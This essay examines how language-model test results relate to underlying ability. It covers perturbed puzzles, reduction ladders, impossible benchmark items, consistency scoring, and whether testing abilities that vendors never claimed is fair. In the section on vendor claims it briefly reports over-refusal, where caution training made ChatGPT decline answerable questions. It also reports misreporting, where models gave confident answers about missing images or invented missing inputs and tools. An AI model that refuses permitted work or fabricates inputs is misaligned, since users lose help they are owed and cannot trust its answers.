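A test score records what a model did with particular questions under particular conditions, but researchers usually want to know what the model is able to do. Cognitive scientists call the first performance and the second competence. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between knowing a language and using it, and in 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define the terms without assuming that a model knows anything in the human sense. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

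Test performance does not always reflect ability. A student may pass an exam by cheating, or fail it by panicking despite having the ability it tests. Researchers often suspect language models of succeeding without the relevant ability, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers almost never consider whether a model has failed despite having it.

### How much one result can show

Suppose a solver who has an ability passes a test with probability a, and a solver who lacks it passes with probability b. A pass then multiplies the odds that the solver has the ability by a/b, and a fail multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b). Here are three tests with invented numbers:

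| Test | a | b | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous puzzle, word for word | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| The same puzzle with new details | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| New details, and thousands of moves to write out | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.63 |

Solving the famous puzzle is almost no evidence of reasoning, because the solver may have memorised the answer. Changing the details makes both success and failure informative. When the solver must also write out thousands of moves, success is still strong evidence of reasoning, but failure is only weak evidence of an inability to reason, since most able solvers would fail too. Much of the argument about language models is about which of these situations a given test resembles.

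### Familiar puzzles with changed details

In January 2024 Fernando Perez-Cruz and Hyun Song Shin of the Bank for International Settlements gave GPT-4 a puzzle called "Cheryl's Birthday", which comes from a 2015 school contest in Singapore and had spread widely online. Cheryl lists ten possible dates: 15, 16 and 19 May, 17 and 18 June, 14 and 16 July, and 14, 15 and 17 August. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date, but he knows Bernard doesn't either. Bernard replies that he didn't know at first but now does, and Albert says that he now knows too.

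Neither Albert nor Bernard starts with enough information to work out the birthday, but each learns something from what the other says. The days 18 and 19 appear only once in the list, so Albert can be sure that Bernard doesn't know the date only if the month is neither May nor June. Bernard can then work out the date, so the day isn't 14, which appears in both July and August. That leaves 16 July, 15 August and 17 August. Albert can now work out the date too, which he couldn't do if the month were August, so the birthday is 16 July.

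GPT-4 solved the puzzle in its original wording but went wrong when Perez-Cruz and Shin changed only incidental details, such as the names and months. They concluded that it did not grasp the puzzle's logic.

Later in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did something similar with grade-school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. To some problems they also added a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

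Fodor (2025) reports in *Line Goes Up?*, a critique of benchmarks, that changing the names and numbers in problems lowered models' accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered it by up to 65 points, and by 17 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Fodor argues that a system that had learned to interpret and solve arithmetic problems would not be so sensitive to either change.

High scores on problems with irrelevant sentences are weak evidence that a model can tell which premises matter if those sentences are obviously out of place. A model could learn to skip them because they are odd, without working out what the problem needs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, point out that some earlier collections use such sentences, for example giving the humidity in a pet shop when the question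 is how many cats are left. They prefer less obvious additions, such as the number of slices in a medium pizza in a problem where Albert buys only large and small ones.

### The reduction ladder

Models have since become much better at handling changed details. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, argue that this does not necessarily mean they reason from scratch. A solver can also use reduction, as people often do, by recognising that a new problem is essentially an old one and reusing its solution. Memorisation is the extreme case, in which the two problems are identical.

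The researchers started with the Muddy Children puzzle to separate reduction from reasoning about what others know. Some children have muddy foreheads, and each child sees every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks them in repeated rounds whether they know if they are muddy. Suppose there are two children, Mia, who is muddy, and Tom, who is clean. Mia sees that Tom is clean, so she knows in the first round that she is muddy. Tom sees that Mia is muddy, so he can't tell whether he is too. In the second round he knows he is clean, because Mia would have been unsure if he had been muddy.

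If what a child has seen and heard leaves both answers possible, the correct reply is "I don't know". The model plays one of ten participants and must reply "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", and a program that checks all the possible situations marks the reply. The researchers moved the puzzle away from its familiar form in steps, which they call a reduction ladder:

1. The model gets the Muddy Children puzzle itself.
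2. Gymnasts replace the children, and each knows who else has reached the Olympic final but not whether she has. The model plays someone famous, chosen so that the right answer contradicts what it knows. In one prompt it is the singer Lizzo, who sees one finalist and hears that there are at least two, so Lizzo must be in the final.
3. Each gymnast knows the results of only a random selection of the others. A grid of 100 digits records who knows whose result, and the coach announces that at most two gymnasts qualified.

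In one prompt of the third kind, the model plays the gymnast Simone Biles, who knows only that two of the others failed to qualify. Four gymnasts said in the first round that they knew their own results, but the grid shows that those four could see them on their sheets. The rest would have been unsure of their own results both if Biles was the only finalist and if there were none. Both situations fit the first-round answers, so the correct reply is "I don't know".

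The researchers tested eight models on 1,320 puzzles of each of the first two kinds and 374 of the third. Four models scored below or barely above what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer, so the main comparison leaves them out. The other four all did worst on the third rung. The researchers also read 100 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's chains of thought per rung and counted how many relied on a known puzzle.

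| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Chains of thought that used reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Muddy Children | 97.6% | 62% |
| Gymnasts who see all the others | 96.7% | 54% |
| Gymnasts who see some of the others | 66.8% | 15% |

Gemini's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the puzzles had new names and a new setting, the kind of change that made GPT-4 fail on Cheryl's birthday. On the third rung, Gemini stopped mentioning familiar puzzles and used the vocabulary of formal logic, but got a third of the answers wrong. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the strong models succeed largely by reducing new puzzles to familiar ones, and struggle when they must reason about knowledge directly.

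The evidence only partly supports that conclusion. The ordinary puzzle can be solved by counting, because if k children are muddy and the father has announced that at least q are, the muddy ones know in round k − q + 1. Random sight lines remove this shortcut, so the solver must work out what each of ten people could have inferred. That makes the third rung harder as well as less familiar, and the solver must also read the grid. People would surely do worse on it too, though the study includes no human scores. The researchers also acknowledge that a chain of thought may misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

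### One rule in two wordings

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Jiang and Zhai kept the rule the same and changed the length and wording of the problems. In each problem, n people stand in a line, and n − 1 shuffled sentences describe neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model is asked whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each problem replaces some of the sentences with equivalent ones, such as "Bob is behind Amy". Unlike the pairs in CORE-100, the two versions contain the same facts, so a model should give the same correct answer to both.

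The results for GPT-4.1 show what average accuracy conceals:

| GPT-4.1 | 4 people | 1,024 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| Both versions right | 97.0% | 56.8% |
| Only one version right | 2.5% | 32.7% |
| Both versions wrong | 0.5% | 10.5% |

With 1,024 people, nearly a third of GPT-4.1's results depended on the wording. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of" lowered its accuracy across all lengths from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of those questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

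In a newer test of irrelevant sentences, Jiang and Zhai added statements about people outside the line. With these additions, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. The changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy alone would have shown almost no effect.

All of these models answered with little or no written reasoning. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original versions. At high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% on the originals and 99.4% on the rewritten versions, for lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with lines of 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the originals and only 65.0% on the rewritten versions. Jiang and Zhai also presented the problems differently in that test, so the extra length may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

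The failures are not necessarily errors of inference. A person at either end of the line appears in only one sentence, which is enough to answer the question. If Amy's only sentence puts her in front of somebody, she is at the front. A solver therefore never has to link facts, but it must find one sentence among as many as 2,047. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their test cannot separate errors of inference from errors of search or reading.

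Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it is right on every version at every length. A finite test can show that a model fails this condition but cannot show that the model meets it. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance was less strict, since it allowed competent speakers to make slips. Under Jiang and Zhai's condition, a person who lost their place while sorting a list of 2,048 names would not be competent at sorting.

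### New questions from mathematicians

Success is better evidence of reasoning when the solver cannot have seen the question. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research mathematics questions that 49 mathematicians wrote between April and mid-May 2026, mostly at a three-day workshop. Each has one definite answer that could not realistically be guessed. To make the questions hard, the organisers accepted only those that at most three of five leading models could solve.

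The models caught up within months:

| Date of test | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Never solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 7, two of them in two modes | 1 | 91 | 1 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro shared the top score in September. The questions, though not the answers, had been public since June, before any model in that round was released. The models could also search the web, and many of the questions are based on recent papers by the people who wrote the questions. Stump and colleagues warn that this may already have raised the September scores and will raise future ones.

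Most of the success cannot be due to publication, however. GPT-5.5 came out in April, before the mathematicians had written most of the questions, so neither it nor its Pro version can have learned most of them in training. GPT-5.5 solved 75 of the questions at least once in 20 attempts, and the Pro version solved 88 at least once in three attempts. The ban on guessable answers makes luck an unlikely explanation.

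Some failures came from test settings or faulty answer keys rather than a lack of mathematical ability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions when it could search the web but not run code, and it often used up its tokens on repeated searches. At a higher effort setting and with code allowed, it solved 90. After an AI-assisted review and their own checks, the authors revised 12 questions and deleted 3. They later corrected four answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems when it reviewed them in 2026.

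### A puzzle that nobody could solve

Faulty questions also contributed to a well-known claim that reasoning models fail when problems get larger. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. One of the four, a river-crossing puzzle, is similar to McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals. Several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. For the larger puzzles, the boat held three people.

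With six pairs or more and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. Take six pairs:

1. On a bank with at least one agent, every actor needs their own agent, so there are at least as many agents as actors.
2. If there are agents on both banks, this holds on both. Since there are six of each in total, each bank must then have equal numbers of agents and actors.
3. The agents start together. The trip that first splits them carries at most three, so at least three remain on the starting bank.
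4. Someone must bring the boat back. To keep the numbers equal, the boat must carry one agent and one actor, unless it returns all the agents and undoes the split. There are now at least four agents on the starting bank.
5. The next trip can carry one pair across again, which undoes the last one, or all the remaining agents, who don't fit in the boat. The agents can therefore never all get across.

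With five pairs, three agents can cross, leaving two behind. When a pair returns, the three agents now on that side all fit in the boat. With four seats, any number of pairs can cross if two pairs repeatedly go over and one brings the boat back.

The researchers counted every attempt at the impossible puzzles as a failure. No list of moves could have solved them, so these failures are not evidence about a model's ability to plan. The puzzles might have shown whether models recognise an impossible problem, as tests based on the captain's age do, but the researchers gave no credit for doing so.

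Alex Lawsen pointed out the error in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. He later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but its point about the river-crossing puzzle is correct. Lawsen also objected to the use of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Solving it with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767 moves, and a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write them all down. Models could write a short program that prints the moves when asked for one.

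The Apple researchers' case also rests on puzzles that can be solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that took 31 moves but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Models also broke down on the Tower of Hanoi even when the researchers gave them the method. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, although a large puzzle may not be hard if the boat is big enough for them to repeat a routine. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight discs, which takes 255 moves, even when they could work in stages. The output limit therefore explains the failures on the tallest towers but not all the failures.

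### Unequal conditions

Researchers show anthropocentric bias, in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, when they hold models to human standards without justifying those standards. One form of it is to assume that a model which fails a test must lack the ability. This overlooks what they call auxiliary factors, which can spoil performance without being part of the ability:

- The task may demand something extra. Hu and Frank tested whether models track grammar by asking which of two sentences was better English, and by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the sentences themselves. The comparison of probabilities often gave better results, because the model did not also have to pass a judgement on grammar.
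- The model may have too little computation available. The models that failed two-hop questions when they had to answer at once, but answered them when they could write out the steps, are an example.
- One process inside the model may interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic can learn a general method and still get answers wrong, because answers they memorised earlier get in the way.

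Comparisons with people can also be unequal. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models only the test. After seeing a few worked examples, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

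Someone can invent an explanation of this kind for any failure. Webb and colleagues found that GPT models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models are bad at. The two sides disagree about whether counting is part of the ability to reason by analogy or an extra demand.

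Researchers can settle such a dispute by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. In the TreeCut experiments, giving the models worked examples revealed an ability in o3-mini that GPT-4o mostly lacked. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend examining the model's internal workings, because behaviour alone may not reveal what went wrong.

Fodor, like other benchmark sceptics, argues that people slip because of limited working memory or lapses of attention, while models fail because they learn superficial regularities instead of the structure of a problem. He cites BERT, an older language model, which was nearly perfect on logic problems drawn in the same way as its training problems but close to chance on the harder problems drawn in a slightly different way. He also argues that published questions end up in training data. GPT-4 scored 65% on a public set of physics questions and 26%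 on newly generated ones.

In February 2025, Fodor doubted that reasoning models would change much. Later results weaken parts of his case. He objected that FrontierMath checks only final answers, so a model might reach them by clever guessing, but AI systems have since done well in First Proof, where experts grade whole proofs. Gemini also handled renamed puzzles easily, which counts against his view, but its drop on the third rung is the kind of failure he predicted.

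Direct evidence also contradicts the strongest version of his view, that models only reproduce surface patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models without giving any examples. The rules were deliberately unlike those of real languages, so imitating familiar text would usually produce the wrong output. Performance varied widely between models, but each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The researchers present this as proof that models can act on the meaning of an instruction, but do not claim that models understand it as people do.

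Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's success because its method differs from a person's. They say a method should be judged by how general it is. A model that has memorised a table of sums is not competent at addition, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a model with an unfamiliar procedure that works for all numbers would be. By this standard, reduction is a legitimate way to solve puzzles, and the objection to Gemini's use of it is that it stopped working when the gymnasts could no longer see all their rivals.

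### Usually right and always right

A model's answers involve some randomness, so it can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In the Leipzig test of 22 May, GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once in 20 attempts but only 27 every time. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 at least once and one every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of consistency on questions that most people find easy. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions, some with pictures. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question four times.

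The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, and they solved every family if one success in four attempts was enough. But if a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four attempts, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80.1 percentage points between the lenient and strict measures.

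A strict score has to be lower, because it requires 16 right answers in a row. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The five models did much better than that, which means their errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text and symbols.

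The strict scores do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The researchers kept a question as the seed for a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. A random sample of easy questions would produce fewer errors.

Kelly and colleagues treat the lenient score as a measure of what a model can do and the strict score as a measure of how reliably it does it. One success is weaker evidence of a capability when the answer is easier to guess. Someone tossing a coin will get a yes-or-no question right at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time, but lucky guesses would not produce the answers to the Leipzig questions.

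Someone who relies on a model needs the strict measure. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right 97% of the time, independently, it will finish the job without an error only 54% of the time.

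## Whether it is fair to test what vendors never claimed

A defender of language models could accept all these results and still object to the tests. Developers train language models to continue text. If a vendor never promised that its model could make deductions from incomplete facts, marking the model down for failing is like marking down a calculator for not being able to spell.

### The case for the objection

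Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) make a scholarly version of this objection in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning and knowledge of everyday life. Both kinds of competence are abilities, so this distinction differs from Chomsky's between competence and performance.

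The distinction between language and reasoning comes from research on the brain. One network of brain areas responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or logic. Some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still play chess and solve sums. If language and reasoning are separate in people, a program could master one without the other. One model, trained on roughly as much language as a child might hear, scored 86% on a grammar benchmark where people score 89%. But models that handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" may not infer that the semantics is better when told that the syntax is.

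Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that a program that writes well must think well. They also warn against assuming that a program that thinks badly must be a poor model of language, and they ask critics who do so to "give language models a break".

They also argue that people mostly write about what is new or unusual, so text is a poor source of facts that everybody knows. Hardly anyone has a reason to write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. This strengthens the objection for implicit premises, because a test of unstated facts targets what a model is least likely to learn from text.

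However, the argument defends language models as models of language, and Mahowald and colleagues still want their reasoning tested. They ask for benchmarks that measure the two kinds of competence separately, and they expect the results to help both science and engineering. They also observed that developers were already adding more specialised training to text prediction. Developers now train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to thousands of mathematics problems, so "trained to continue text" describes only the first stage of these models' training.

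The calculator is also a poor comparison. An ordinary calculator has no letter keys, so nobody expects it to spell. A chatbot accepts any question, and it often answers a faulty one as confidently as a sound one. A closer parallel is a calculator that gives 600 when asked to divide 600 by zero. It would be defective even if its manual never mentioned zero. Similarly, solving word problems includes noticing that nobody can work out Anna's bill without the price.

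### Three reasons to run a test

Whether it matters that a vendor never claimed an ability depends on why someone tests for it. They may want to check a claim, decide whether a product suits a particular use, or find out what a system can do.

The objection is right if the aim is to check a vendor's claim. A vendor that promises only fluent prose has not broken its promise when its model invents the price of a tyre. A claim also has to be specific enough to check, so some outside reviewers study vendors' reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's report on two models with its earlier reports and with those from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable they are.

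The objection is much weaker when the aim is to decide whether a product suits a use. The dog owner in AbstentionBench who wants to know how much Prednisone to give needs a model that asks for the dog's weight, whatever the vendor promised.

A disclaimer can change who is to blame for a model's errors, but not how often they happen. In its notes on GPT-2, a 2019 model, OpenAI wrote that it did not support uses that "require the generated text to be true", according to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. A publisher who filled an encyclopedia with GPT-2's output could hardly blame OpenAI for the falsehoods. But a publisher still considering this would need to know how often the model was wrong, which only a test could show.

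It is also fair to test what vendors never claimed when researchers want to learn what a system can do, because the vendor often doesn't know either. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 announcement of GPT‑4 that it was still discovering tasks the model could do with images. Few researchers expected that training models to predict words would teach them so much grammar. Tests limited to vendors' claims would have missed abilities as well as failures.

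Vendors invite such tests. OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT partly to learn its weaknesses, and AI enthusiasts soon posted many examples on Twitter, as *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* describes. With GPT-4, OpenAI published software that anyone can use to test its models and report failures, and included ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong as an example for others to follow.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed

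The objection also assumes that vendors have claimed little, which has become less true over time. Even in 2022, OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT could "challenge incorrect premises". In the first sample conversation on the launch page, a user pastes in code that doesn't work and asks how to fix it. ChatGPT replies that it needs more context and asks whether this is all the code, so OpenAI was showing off the behaviour that missing-premise tests measure.

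The same page also lists the model's weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that the model should ideally ask about an ambiguous request but usually guessed what the user meant. It added that training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer, a trade-off that later researchers also met when they trained models to abstain. Soon after the launch, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman warned people not to use ChatGPT for important topics, The Decoder reported.

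When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it reported that the model scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam. It also acknowledged that the model could make "simple reasoning errors" that seemed inconsistent with its other abilities, and advised great care in high-stakes uses, with safeguards suited to each use.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 as a model trained "to perform complex reasoning". With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, and it outscored experts with PhDs on a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. After this announcement, nobody could defend OpenAI's reasoning models by saying the company had never claimed they could reason. But the claim was about complete problems, and the announcement contains nothing about missing information.

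Vendors' later claims about mathematics also concern complete problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, from late 2026, Anthropic offers the model of that name to people and organisations "taking on their hardest technical work".

OpenAI's claims for GPT-5 were closer to the subject. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and Altman compared using the model to talking to "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5, when reasoning, was more honest about tasks that are "impossible, underspecified, or missing key tools". As evidence, it cited a test that removed every image from a set of questions about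 images. The older o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

This makes Tong and colleagues' benchmark of incomplete mathematics problems, MPB, a fair test of OpenAI's claim. GPT-5 scored highest on it but still gave a definite answer to most of the problems. OpenAI claimed an improvement rather than a particular level of reliability, so these results don't contradict it. They would, however, surprise a customer who took the announcement to mean that GPT-5 usually notices when a fact is missing. The results of the two tests probably differ so much because a missing picture is obvious, whereas a contest problem that omits the points for each answer still looks complete.

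OpenAI also promoted GPT-5 as a health partner that flags concerns and asks its own questions. Huang and colleagues' medical decision trees therefore come close to testing an advertised feature, and GPT-5 did worse on them when more facts were missing.

Vendors now publish more detail in system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic claims better reasoning on new mathematical and scientific problems. It also reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs". But on factual questions it must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

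The card's contents list includes tests of mathematics and factual errors, but none of word problems with a missing premise. The closest tests are in the card that Anthropic published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers false premises and input hallucinations. In an input hallucination, the model claims to have a tool it wasn't given or invents the contents of a missing input. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

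Neither test measures how a model responds when Anna's problem lacks a price. A model can reject a false premise because it contradicts facts the model has learned, but a missing premise doesn't contradict any fact. The test of missing inputs is closer, since the model has to detect that something is missing, but a missing document is probably easier to detect than a missing number in a story that otherwise makes sense.

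Vendors have also described how they want models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) made clarifying questions part of the default style for conversations, which is an aim rather than a claim about how often models ask them. None of these announcements gives the rate at which a model notices a missing premise in a word problem, so researchers testing this skill have no advertised figure to check and can test only broader claims, such as the one about underspecified tasks.

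### Valid for a use

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted for a particular use, not of the test itself. A written driving test can validly measure whether someone knows the rules of the road, but not whether they can park.

Under this rule, whether a test is fair does not depend on what the vendor promised. Anyone who uses a score to predict how a model will behave in some job needs evidence that the two are correlated. Fodor argues that benchmark designers rarely provide such evidence. He describes interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions about language models, most of whom doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks. He also says that coaching people for an IQ test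 raises their scores but makes the test a worse predictor of their performance on other tasks, and he expects the same of models that developers tune to do well on benchmarks.

The criticism applies to missing-premise tests too. A shop might want a chatbot that notices when a customer's order lacks a size. A good score on TreeCut, whose problems link the prices of items such as burgers and pies, would support that use only if models that do well on TreeCut also do well on orders. There is some reason to doubt this, because a model trained on TreeCut-style problems scored poorly even on MPB, another test of missing facts in mathematics.

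Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose a different target for evaluation. They argue that "intelligence" has no stable definition, and that scores on tests of it are poor predictors of which models people prefer or which do well on practical tasks. They would measure generality instead, which they define as a model's average performance over the whole range of tasks it may face. If Q(t) is the share of task t in that range and f(t) is how well the model does on it, then

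generality = sum over all tasks of Q(t) × f(t)

An invented example shows how much depends on Q. Model A correctly handles 95% of complete requests and 20% of incomplete ones, while Model B correctly handles 90% and 80%.

| Share of requests that are incomplete | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.5% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 88.0% |

The two models tie when about 8% of requests are incomplete. A benchmark of only complete problems would always favour A, so it would mislead a buyer whose customers often leave out information. This comparison depends on what people actually ask, not on the vendor's claims, so a judgement of generality is only as good as the estimate of those requests.

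Dhar and colleagues also want to account for difficulty, since two models with the same average may fail on different kinds of task. Their formula for this doesn't work well because it gives a higher generality score to a model whose successes are less spread out along a scale of difficulty. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond would score about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 would score about 0.11. Their argument for testing a wide range of tasks doesn't depend on this formula.

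### What the law expects of a vendor

Lawmakers have had to decide how far a company's description of a product limits the company's responsibility. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends. Evidence of that intention includes the instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements. A provider therefore cannot promise expert reasoning in an advertisement and then rely on a narrower description in the manual.

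The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that mark students' work or decide who gets into a school, must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. If teachers will predictably give a marking system incomplete questions, the provider has to consider the resulting risks, even if it instructs teachers not to do so in the manual.

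Part of the Act supports the objection. Providers must test a high-risk system against measures that suit the system's intended purpose, much as test theory ties validity to a particular use. Using a chatbot for arithmetic does not by itself make it high-risk, so these duties don't cover most situations in which Anna might ask about her tyres.

American consumer-protection law concentrates on what companies claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims, including implied ones, before making them. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. The company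 had trained the detector to classify only academic writing, according to the FTC, so the 98% figure would have misled customers with any other kind of text.

However, American law generally tolerates vague praise that no one could test, such as a vendor calling a model its smartest yet. Altman's remark about talking to a PhD-level expert described how using GPT-5 felt, so it would be hard to prove false. But anyone with the questions and access to the model could check a statement that it gives confident answers about missing images 9% of the time.

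The comparison with law is limited, because these rules determine what a company owes its customers, not what researchers may test. But they show that a vendor's silence about a use is not always a defence, at least when the use is predictable and the stakes are high.

### From one test to a headline

Even when a narrow test is fair, basing a headline such as "AI cannot reason" on it is unfair, whatever the vendor claimed. "AI" covers many systems, "reason" covers several skills that models have in different degrees, and "cannot" rules out success under any conditions. The four kinds of puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking* could not support so broad a conclusion.

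A vendor's exaggeration does not justify a headline saying that its model can't reason. One clear counterexample would refute a claim that the model never invents a missing fact, but it would not show whether the model can reason. To refute a claim that the model rarely invents facts, a critic would need a rate from a fair sample of problems, not just a collection of embarrassing examples.

Optimistic headlines often contain the same mistake. Fodor criticises the World Economic Forum for concluding that models had overtaken people at various cognitive tasks because they had done so on benchmarks of those tasks. That follows only if the benchmarks represent the tasks well. OpenAI similarly went from exam results to "expert-level intelligence", though it published the results alongside the slogan.

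A fair report of a test result names the model, the kind of problem and the instructions the model was given. For example, GPT-4o gave false answers to 64% of TreeCut's unanswerable problems with chains of eight links, even though the prompt told it to say so if information was missing. This would be equally true if OpenAI had never claimed anything about GPT-4o, and it doesn't show how a newer model would do.
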